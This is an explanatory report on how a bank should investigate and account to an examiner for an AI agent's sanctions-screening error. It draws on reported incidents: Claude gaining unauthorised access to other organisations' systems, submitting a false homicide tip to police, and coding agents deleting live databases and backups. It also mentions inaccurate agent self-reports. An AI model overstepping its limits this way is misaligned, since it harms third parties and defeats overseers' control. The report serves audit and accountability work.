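The bank can now look for other cases of the same failure. Suppose the agent has handled 180,000 alerts in 90 days, and a database query finds 1,260 payments that the bank released after the agent searched only for a trading name. Software then checks the legal names against the sanctions list from the day of each payment and finds two more matches. This search doesn't use a language model, so an examiner can repeat it and get the same answer. It works only if the traces contain every tool call.

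The query finds only this kind of error. To look for others, analysts review a random sample of 300 of the remaining alerts and find no mistakes. Up to about 1% of the remaining alerts, or nearly 1,800, could still be wrong.

An investigator can easily miss a case, as Anthropic's search for security incidents shows. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The scan relied on an agent's search and missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic noticed the gap in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

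Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding known cases again is a useful check that the bank can copy, but four cases are very few. By the Wilson formula used for reviewers' catch rates, a search that finds four out of four might still catch only about half of such incidents. All four also came from evaluations built by the same partner, so other kinds of incident might be harder to find.

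### Writing the account

The bank's account for the examiner should separate what the records establish, what the reruns suggest and what nobody can find out:

| Established from records | Estimated from reruns and repeated reviews, with 95% intervals | Not knowable |
|---|---|---|
| The agent searched only for "Norvale Trading" and recommended "dismiss" | It makes this mistake in about 15% of runs (5% to 36%) | Why it left out the legal name in the original run |
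| The legal name was on the sanctions list that day | When the agent found the match, it escalated the alert in 17 of 17 reruns (82% to 100%) | Whether the original run would have ended in "escalate" if the agent had found the match |
| Analyst 117 approved the dismissal after 36 seconds without opening the sanctions result | About 90% of analysts would approve it under the same conditions (60% to 98%) | Whether analyst 117 would have noticed the error with five minutes |
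| The bank released two other payments to companies on the list after the same incomplete search | Up to about 1% of the other alerts may contain mistakes, based on a sample of 300 | How many frauds neither the customers nor the bank recognised |

The bank could write, "In 20 reruns under the recorded conditions, the agent escalated the alert 17 times. We cannot determine why the original run did not." It would be false to write, "The agent gave the right answer when retested, so this was an isolated error," because the agent failed to escalate the alert in three of the reruns.

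The account should also say when the error happened, when the bank discovered it and when the bank reported it. If the bank later corrects the account, it should keep the earlier version.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the actions into four categories, including submitting sensitive forms. The company says the cases found so far had minimal impact.

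In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the website contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

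The incident is well established because two organisations hold records of it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs. Anthropic then told the police, who found the submission in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them (Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)).

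The instructions prohibited the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. So someone had set limits for the whole test in advance, but nobody at Anthropic could have approved this tip, because the company didn't know about it until September.

ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model submitted the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police learned of it on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Detection took 72 of the 81 days. A daily search of the logs for submitted forms might have shortened the delay, but better logging wouldn't have, because the logs already contained the evidence.

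Even the reporting date is uncertain. A note in Anthropic's report gives 8 October. Bot Mutiny cites a TechCrunch report that the company notified the police on the 7th and met them the next day, which may explain the difference. When sources disagree like this, a bank's timeline should list both dates and their sources.

The model's reason belongs in the third column. Anthropic says Claude "appears to have only been producing example content" and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, but that further analysis may change its view of these cases. The police haven't explained why the tip went to spam, so it's unclear whether a similar tip would have reached a detective.

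Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also built tools that blocked every case described in the report when it tested them. The tools needed to pass that test, but passing is only weak evidence that they work, since a tool can block known cases and still miss new ones.

### A deleted production database

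In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of a startup called PocketOS. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) identifies the agent as Cursor, running on a Claude Opus model. It was working on a routine task and had access to a key to the database. The deletion took nine seconds, and the agent then produced an apology, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026).

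An investigator could not reconstruct the deletion from an apology, and would need the exact command, the account that ran it and the database host's own records. The backups were also lost. If a company stores its audit trail where the agent can delete it, one mistake could likewise destroy both the data and the evidence.

Assigning the routine task did not amount to approving the deletion. Press reports can't replace the session log, which should show whether the agent asked for permission and whether anyone read the command. The agent may not have asked, because many users of coding agents let some commands run automatically. Nobody is likely to stop a nine-second deletion once it has begun.

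A company soon notices that its live database is gone, whereas the false tip went unnoticed for ten weeks. Sometimes the agent itself reports the mistake. According to *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Antipov, 2026), Claude Opus 5 did so in a similar case in July, after it mistook a live database for a test one and deleted the data. Backups restored only part of the data. A company should act on such a report at once but check the details, which can be wrong, as in the Replit incident described earlier.

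*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security software vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. The count shows that such accidents recur but not how likely they are, because nobody knows how many runs went well or how many failures stayed private.

### What the analyst's approval settles

If the approval record is reliable, it shows who accepted the agent's recommendation, when, and for which payment. It also shows that the agent had permission to release the £48,000, so the bank can't tell the examiner that the software acted alone.

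Analyst 117 approved the request but may not have had a fair chance of finding the error. The analyst handled 600 requests in six hours that day, an average of 36 seconds each, when a careful review takes five minutes. The approval screen showed "no sanctions match" but not the name the agent had searched for. The analyst could have opened the full result, but doing that for every request would have made the queue grow.

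Under these conditions, the approval is good evidence that the analyst made a decision, but not that anyone checked the payment. Since nine of ten colleagues made the same decision, replacing the analyst would probably not prevent the next error. The bank could reasonably treat the approval as an individual mistake if most colleagues had refused the request and the analyst had had five minutes to review it, with the legal name and the searched name side by side on the screen.

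None of this shifts responsibility away from the bank. Ren and colleagues cite a briefing on algorithmic trading in which ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, holds firms fully responsible even for algorithms that others supply. The briefing doesn't cover payment alerts, but the OCC similarly says that using AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations.

The examiner should also ask who at the bank decided that the agent could go live without a rule on legal names, who approved the screen, and who set the number of analysts. If analysts had complained about the workload, the examiner should find out who received the complaints and how they responded. These people had more time than analyst 117 and more power to prevent the error, so the bank needs to keep records of their decisions as well.
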